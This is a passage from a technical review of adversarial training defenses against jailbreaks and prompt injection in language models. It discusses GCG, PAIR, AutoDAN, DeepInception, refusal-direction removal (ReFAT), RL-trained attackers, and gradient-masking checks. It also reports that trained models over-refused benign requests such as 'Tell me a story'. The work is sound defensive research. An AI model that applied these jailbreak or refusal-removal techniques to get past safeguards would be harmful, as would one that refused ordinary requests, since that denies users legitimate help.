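Standard benchmarks can miss refusals because testers often run them without the chat format that users get. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, Zephyr with CAT refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308. None of the other trained models refused more than 20.

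While chatting with the trained models, they noticed that the models refused commands but accepted the same requests when phrased politely, whether or not the content was harmful. R2D2, for instance, wouldn't respond to "Tell me a story" but would if asked politely. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, and a small shift in the embeddings doesn't change a sentence's grammar. The models had partly learned to recognize the style of the dataset, as in label leaking, except that the clue was in the requests rather than the attack.

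CAT did not fully protect the models against politely worded harmful requests. It reduced the success rate of these requests from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral and from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr. These rates may be too low, because the automatic judge marked several harmful answers as safe.

A newer method, MixAT, adds some attacks on real tokens to the embedding attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this works better than training on embedding attacks alone and takes about as long.

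### Short suffixes against long ones

Another way to save computation is to keep attacking tokens but search for a shorter string. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on adversarial suffixes of length about $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model.

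The proof concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=w^\top x_i$, where the weights $w$ are hidden and differ between prompts. The model, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity, must predict the label of a new $x$ with $d$ entries. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and may shift each of their inputs by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$. These shifted examples represent the tokens of a jailbreak suffix.

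The exact worst case is hard to analyze, so Fu and colleagues train on a formula that is always at least as large, for which they can write down the trained model exactly. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and the attacker uses $M_{\text{test}}$, then for some constant $C$ the error under attack is at most

$$C\left[\,d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\Big(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\Big)^{4}\,\right]$$

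This assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the rest of the prompt and that $\varepsilon$ grows like $\sqrt d$. Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, and only through the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$.

If training uses 16 tokens and the attacker uses 256, the ratio is $\sqrt{256}/16=1$, the same as for 8 tokens in training and 64 in the attack. When the attacker quadruples the attack length, the defender only has to double the training length to keep the bound the same. But $C$ is unknown, so the bound doesn't show that training with 16 tokens is enough to protect any real chatbot against an attack with 256.

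The theorem also doesn't show that training on short attacks is as good as training on long ones. If the training attacks were also 256 tokens long, the last term would be 65,536 times smaller. At a ratio of 1 it is about $N^2$, which is a weak guarantee for a long prompt. The theorem limits how quickly the guarantee weakens as attacks get longer, but the guarantee may be poor to begin with.

In their experiments, Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then tested the models against suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens from five attacks: GCG, BEAST, AmpleGCG, GCQ and a token-level method called AutoDAN, which is different from the genetic algorithm of the same name. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced every attack's success by at least 30% at every length they tested.

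For GCG, the success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. For BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant only on some models, and on Llama 3 8B it was zero for GCQ. For the other two attacks it was mostly absent, which Fu and colleagues attribute to training having reduced their success almost to zero. Any quantity that rises with the attacker's length and falls with the defender's would probably correlate with the success rate too, so the correlations don't single out the square root.

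Using shorter suffixes saves training time, but much less than using embedding attacks does. Training Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

The theorem doesn't cover attacks that use no suffix. Fu and colleagues tried two of these, PAIR and DeepInception, which sets the request inside a fictional scenario:

| Suffix length in training | PAIR, Vicuna 7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B |
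|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Training on suffixes of only five tokens gave these models considerable protection against attacks that look nothing like those suffixes. But PAIR still succeeded against Vicuna about half the time, and training on longer suffixes didn't help.

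### More search, other attacks and other positions

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested several ways robustness might carry over. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers, for example of spam, and trained them against attacks recomputed in each round. It is easy to judge whether an attack on a classifier has succeeded, but the results may not apply to chatbots.

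The main training attack was GCG with a suffix of ten tokens. It started with 8 search steps per example and rose to 64 by the end, because against a fixed number of steps the later models became so robust that the attack hardly ever succeeded. The team then tested the models in several ways:

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | robustness carried over at every model size |
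| GCG | BEAST, 25-token suffix | robustness carried over at every model size |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | large models kept most of it, small ones less |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the beginning | no model reliably kept it |
| Random tokens | GCG | small models gained something, large ones less |

BEAST's suffixes are longer than GCG's, but Howe and colleagues consider BEAST the weaker attack, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Doubling the GCG steps is a fairer test of whether training against a limited search protects against a longer one, and the trained models resisted that attack too. In a later version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, further rounds of training brought the attack success rate below 5% for models of all sizes.

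The random-token attack searches the same kind of suffix as GCG but without guidance, so training on it is close to the case the FGSM analogy warns about. On small models, this training still lowered GCG's success rate from over 95% to under 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule about unexpected suffixes, and that large models already had little to gain from such a rule.

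The failure against attacks at the beginning of the text has a different cause. GCG searched well during training, but it always put the attack in the same position. Larger models were better at resisting attacks in a slightly different position, but no model resisted attacks in a completely different one.

Even where robustness carries over, the attacker keeps an advantage. For a model of a given size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the computation the attacker needed for the same success rate by less than a factor of two. The defender's position improved with model size, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

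### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea as CAT to the network's hidden layers, using gradients to find harmful changes to their activations. Xhonneux and colleagues report that an early version, by Casper and colleagues, in some cases made models more likely to forget triggers planted in their training data. The attack doesn't have to find these triggers, because it acts on the activations.

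Yu and colleagues avoid the search altogether. Their method, ReFAT, builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that refusals depend largely on one direction in a model's activations. To estimate this direction, they subtract the average activation on harmless requests, $B$, from the average on harmful ones, $H$, and then remove the direction from an activation $h$:

$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x),\qquad h'(x)=h(x)-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h(x)$$

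where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Removing the direction makes a harmful request look harmless to the model.

They then found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks also shifted the activations of three models away from the refusal direction. When they restored the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This is stronger evidence than the shift alone, because it shows that the attacks need the shift to succeed.

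During training, ReFAT removes the direction from a random share of the harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Yu and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral 7B, using 400 harmful requests and averaging over three judges:

| Training | Passes per example | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Jailbreaks by people | Direction removed |
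|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | – | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Refusals without an attack | 2 | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| R2D2's method | 2,572 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| CAT | 22 | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| ReFAT | 2.5 | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |

ReFAT takes barely more compute than ordinary refusal training, and it matches or beats the methods that search for attacks, except on AutoDAN, where R2D2's method does one point better. Its MMLU score is 58.2%, down from 58.9%. On Llama 3 8B, the team also tested a released LAT model, which had a lower attack success rate than ReFAT against GCG (9.1% versus 13.3%) but a higher one against PAIR (20.7% versus 11.5%).

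Yu and colleagues claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations. Their evidence is that it usually did more harm than 99 random directions of the same length. This is weak evidence, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions is unlikely to matter much. Comparing it with a gradient search would have been a much stricter test.

They also found that the GCG attacks that still worked often pushed the model into another language or unusual slang, while the harmless requests used to compute the direction were ordinary English instructions. The text attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings, so the table doesn't measure what an attacker could do by deliberately exploiting this gap.

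### How close the cheap attacks came

An attack that takes little compute is enough for adversarial training as long as it causes nearly as much loss as a strong one. For embedding attacks, the closest thing to a measurement of this comes from Xhonneux and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG across several versions of Gemma 2B. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation rests on only four models. A high correlation also doesn't show that the two losses are close on any one model.

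Training against short suffixes, which take less compute, also helps against longer ones, even though the short-suffix attack covers less. So the training attack doesn't have to cover the whole threat model. It's enough if the model can't easily become safe against the training attack without also becoming safe against the others. This seems to hold for suffixes of different lengths, but not for suffixes and prefixes.

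For ReFAT, the results allow a direct comparison before and after training. The table sets the success rate of removing the refusal direction beside that of the best of the four text attacks:

| Model | Direction removed, before | Best text attack, before | Direction removed, after ReFAT | Best text attack, after ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 29.9% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 77.4% | 21.1% | 28.5% |
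| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 11.6% |

Before training, the low-compute attack was stronger than every text attack on all three models, whereas the one-step attack on Inception v3 was weak from the start. After training, a text attack did better on two of the three models. FGSM also becomes weaker relative to other attacks when a classifier learns to resist it, but here the text attacks had become much less successful too. If the models had collapsed as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's classifier did, the text attacks would have kept working.

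## Telling real robustness from a weakened attack

The text attacks were useful evidence about ReFAT because they had played no part in its training. Image researchers have more systematic checks for the same purpose, and most of them rely on a simple fact about maxima. If every input in a set $\mathcal{S}_1$ also belongs to a larger set $\mathcal{S}_2$, then

$$\max_{\mathcal{S}_1}L\;\le\;\max_{\mathcal{S}_2}L$$

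An attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less. If it still does worse, its search has failed, and its low success rate is poor evidence that the model is robust.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model's gradients are masked:

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack | Many small steps can reach any image that one large step can |
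| A transfer attack beats a white-box attack | An attacker who can see the network can also run the transfer attack |
| An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails | Such an attack could replace the whole picture |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none | A useful gradient should guide the search better than chance |
| A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate | Every image allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed |

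The adversarially trained Inception v3 shows the second sign, but only when both attacks take a single step. Multi-step attacks fool the model more often than transferred images do, so a tester who used only multi-step attacks would miss this sign but would already have found the weakness. The collapsed classifier that Teymourian and colleagues examined shows the fifth sign, because FGSM did more damage at 2/255 than at 6/255.

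A random first step, which exposed the masking in Inception v3, is another useful check.

Testers also have to decide how many steps to run the attack for. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on how many the attack needed to converge. If the search converges on a poor local maximum, more steps won't help, but restarting from a different point can.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, found that seven had masked gradients, and chose attacks on those seven to suit the cause of the masking. Where a defense processed the picture with a step that has no derivative, they ran that step normally but computed the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged or had been replaced by a smooth function. Where a defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They stayed within the limits that each defense's developers had claimed. They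 broke six defenses fully, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing accuracy to 55%. These figures leave out the adversarial training that some developers had added. The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and its developers had already checked for all five signs of masking.

### A defense that passed every check

Researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense did not rely on masking, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add, shows none of the five signs but still relies on masking.

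They trained an image classifier with and without noise on its weights, using random-start FGSM at a limit of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy was 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. Averaging changes nothing for the network without noise, so its accuracy stays at 50.9%, which means the noise had made the classifier less robust.

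The signs probably failed here because they only compare attacks with one another, and noise can weaken every gradient attack without changing their order of strength. Averaging exposes this kind of masking, but Popovic and colleagues caution that this extra test may not cover every case.

### Stopping training before the collapse

A stronger attack can also be useful during training. Wong and colleagues trained against FGSM and, at the end of each epoch, ran five-step PGD on a single batch of 128 training pictures. A sudden drop in accuracy under PGD meant that catastrophic overfitting had begun, so they stopped the run and kept the network from before the collapse. They tried this on the two versions of FGSM that had ended with no robustness:

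| Training attack | Early stopping | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | no | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
| FGSM from the original picture | yes | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 minutes |
| FGSM with doubled step, random start | no | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| FGSM with doubled step, random start | yes | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 minutes |

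The check takes little compute. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches, and FGSM training computes two gradients for each, so the check's five extra gradients add less than 1%. A batch of 128 images gives only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about four percentage points when accuracy is near 40%. This is precise enough to detect a fall to zero but could miss a slow decline.

The larger drop is in clean accuracy, at 14 to 15 points. The runs stopped after roughly two-thirds of the usual time, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still high. Networks typically gain much of their final accuracy as that rate falls toward zero, so the drop probably comes from unfinished training. Avoiding the collapse works better than stopping when it happens. Random-start FGSM with a step of 10/255 ran to the end and did better on both measures.

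Wong and colleagues tested the final networks with a much stronger PGD attack than the five-step one they used to decide when to stop training, so the reported robustness doesn't depend on the five-step attack being a good test.

### What could play PGD's part for language models

PGD is a good test of an image classifier's robustness partly because it takes fairly little compute and needs little adjustment from one ordinary network to the next. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple programs like this break image defenses far more effectively than any person could. This is unusual in computer security, where the best attacks mostly come from human ingenuity, as they tend to for language models.

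Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human attackers on 29 prompt-injection scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defense. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios and the humans in 100%. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario. The humans came from a red-teaming competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and a scenario counted as a success for them if at least one participant succeeded.

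This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was roughly as good as a skilled individual and much worse than a crowd. But the participants didn't know which defenses they faced, and might have needed fewer attempts if they had.

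The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would do much better. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD, in contrast, reached similar losses across many restarts. So when PGD stops improving, that is decent evidence that little more damage is possible, but a search for prompts may stall just because of an unlucky run.

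Learned attackers can stall too. The reinforcement-learning attacker that eventually bypassed DataSentinel scored poorly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved quickly. A tester with a smaller budget would have concluded that the detector was secure.

### No agreed worst case

Even an ideal search would need a definition of the worst prompt. The set of possible prompts is finite in principle, as it is for images, because a language model's context window limits their length. But people disagree about how to rank harmful replies and about whether a rewritten prompt still asks for the same thing, since an attacker can soften a request until the answer is harmless.

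Treating every reply as either harmful or harmless simplifies the measurement, but it makes the worst case for a given goal 1 if any prompt succeeds and 0 otherwise. If determined attackers can eventually break nearly every model on nearly every goal, almost all the worst cases are 1, and we can't use them to tell whether one model is safer than another. Models still differ in how hard it is to find a prompt that works.

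### Risk as a function of attack compute

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure that difficulty in arithmetic operations. A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. They add up the operations for all the passes an attack makes through the target, the attacking model and the judge, and plot the share of requests broken against average operations per request. They report how many operations an attack needs to break half of the requests.

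They tested GCG, PAIR and a collection of fixed jailbreak templates. Tulu 3 is useful here because its developers released a version after each stage of training. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. These are attack success rates on HarmBench after at most ten steps, with the computation for the cheapest attack in trillions of operations:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Computation to break half |
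|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example conversations | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences between replies | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 24.5 |

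Safety training made Qwen3-4B more robust to PAIR and much less robust to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to training on attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings don't resemble. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why GCG's success rate nearly doubled. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have seen a clear improvement. An attacker free to choose would use the templates, which took only 16% more effort to break half of the requests after the training.

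Tulu 3 was most robust after the first stage of training. The easiest attack took half as much effort after the last stage as after the first, and people would normally use the final version.

The GCG figures come from a search of ten steps with 128 candidates each. That makes 1,280 candidates, about half a percent of the standard 256,000, so a longer search might change the ranking. The team also didn't adapt any attack to a particular model.

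Counting operations can mislead when the models differ in size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the requests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one, which has half a billion parameters. But each pass through the larger model takes about 15 times as many operations, so most of the increase is due to its size, and the attacker needed only slightly more steps. This problem mostly disappears when the two models are the same size, as in the Qwen3-4B pair.

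Researchers also disagree about whether a defense is good enough if it only makes attacks expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Both positions are reasonable, because a company may be satisfied with deterring casual misuse, but the expense that achieves this may not deter a government.

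### A new attacker for each defense

Instead of giving every model the same attacks, testers can train a new attacker against each one. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did this for two defenses. Both train on pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an attack added. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to answer the attacked prompt as the original model answered the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead compares the models' internal activations, minimizing

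$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|\,h_\theta(p_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{orig}}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\,\big\|^2$$

Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The sum covers only the tokens shared at the end of both prompts, typically about six.

For prompt injection, the attacker was a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning gave it about 19,200 attempts against each defended model. It then wrote eight attacks for each test case, and a case counted as broken if any of them made the target begin its reply with a chosen word. The fixed attacks were four templates from the same benchmark, and their rates are averages:

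| Model | ACT, fixed attacks | BCT, fixed attacks | ACT, trained attacker | BCT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

Because the trained attacker had eight tries, its rates are not directly comparable with those of the fixed attacks. The two defenses can still be compared under the same kind of attack. On Qwen3-8B, they look almost equally good against fixed attacks, but the trained attacker broke 94.4% of cases with BCT and 59.3% with ACT. On GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking reverses. (For Phi-4 and Gemma, Shah and colleagues give slightly different figures in a second table.)

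On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker broke 37.0% of cases against ACT with eight tries each, while the fixed templates averaged 39.3% with one try. At least one template must have matched or beaten that average, and the attacker could presumably have written something similar. So its search fell short, and 37.0% underestimates ACT's weakness. The same happened with jailbreaks on Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, where fixed attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time and a trained attacker broke only 36% of requests despite 40 tries at each.

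Some of the best results are hard to interpret. On Qwen3-8B with ACT, the trained jailbreak attacker never succeeded. The model may be very robust, or the attacker may have had too few partial successes to learn from. Attackers trained the same way broke every request on the undefended Qwen3-8B, which shows that this training method can work, but not that it works against a defended model. A stricter test would start from an attacker that already breaks the undefended model and continue its training against the defended one.

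### Keeping a stronger attacker out of training

These methods suggest a test that developers could run during safety training. They would choose an attacker that is stronger than the training attack and searches differently, and never train on its prompts. At regular intervals, they would run both attacks on the current model $\theta_t$. If $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{held}}$ are the losses that the two attacks cause, then the loss $G_t$ that the training attack misses satisfies

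$$G_t\;\ge\;L_{\text{held}}(\theta_t)-L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)$$

Developers can measure the gap on the right-hand side. A large gap proves that the training attack is missing something, but a small gap is inconclusive because the held-out attacker may be missing the same thing.

For language models, developers could use attack success rates as the losses. Both attackers need the same goals, judge and rule for counting a success, and their budgets should stay constant throughout training. Otherwise the gap could change for reasons unrelated to the model.

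In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed run, the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD rose from 3.4 to 86.7 points. TAP succeeded 7.5 points less often than GCG on Zephyr, but 76.5 points more often on R2D2. If R2D2's developers had run TAP as a held-out attack during training, they could have noticed that GCG's success rate no longer reflected how vulnerable the model was.

Interpreting the gap requires knowing the held-out attack's success rate. Suppose the training attack's success rate falls from 90% to 10% and the held-out attack's falls from 95% to 40%. The gap has grown from 5 to 30 points, but the model is much safer than before. If the held-out attack's rate had stayed at 95%, the training would have achieved almost nothing against it. In either case, determining whether the model has disrupted the training attack's search or learned to recognize its prompts still requires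 testing those prompts on other models.

### What the held-out attacker would miss

Testing a detector with a broader attack than the one used in training can still give false reassurance. DataSentinel passed such a test by its developers, but the attack they used was evidently too weak to reveal the problem that a reinforcement-learning attacker later exploited.

Neither attacker is likely to find a hidden trigger. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, both attackers will appear to fail, so the gap won't reveal it. Using several held-out attackers with different methods, and a second judge, would reduce these risks but not remove them.

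Reusing the held-out attacker also weakens the test, even if its prompts never enter the training data. Suppose a team trains 20 models that an attacker can each break 10% of the time, and tests each on 100 goals. By chance, the best of them would show a rate of about 5%. Testing on new goals would correct that error, but it would not help if the team had repeatedly chosen settings that happen to stop this attacker. The chosen model might then resist this attacker on any goal and still be vulnerable to other attackers. The ELLE image classifiers, which Pan and Yao selected with ten-step PGD, had a similar problem when tested with AutoAttack.

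Nasr and colleagues warn that automated attacks should not become a target for defenses. Developers could therefore monitor training with one attacker and save another for a single test at the end. Wong and colleagues did something similar when they used a short PGD search to decide when to stop training and a longer one to measure the result. For a language model, the final test should include human attackers while people still find attacks that programs miss. If developers train on the prompts those people found, the prompts become part of a fixed attack set, and the next version needs a new final test.
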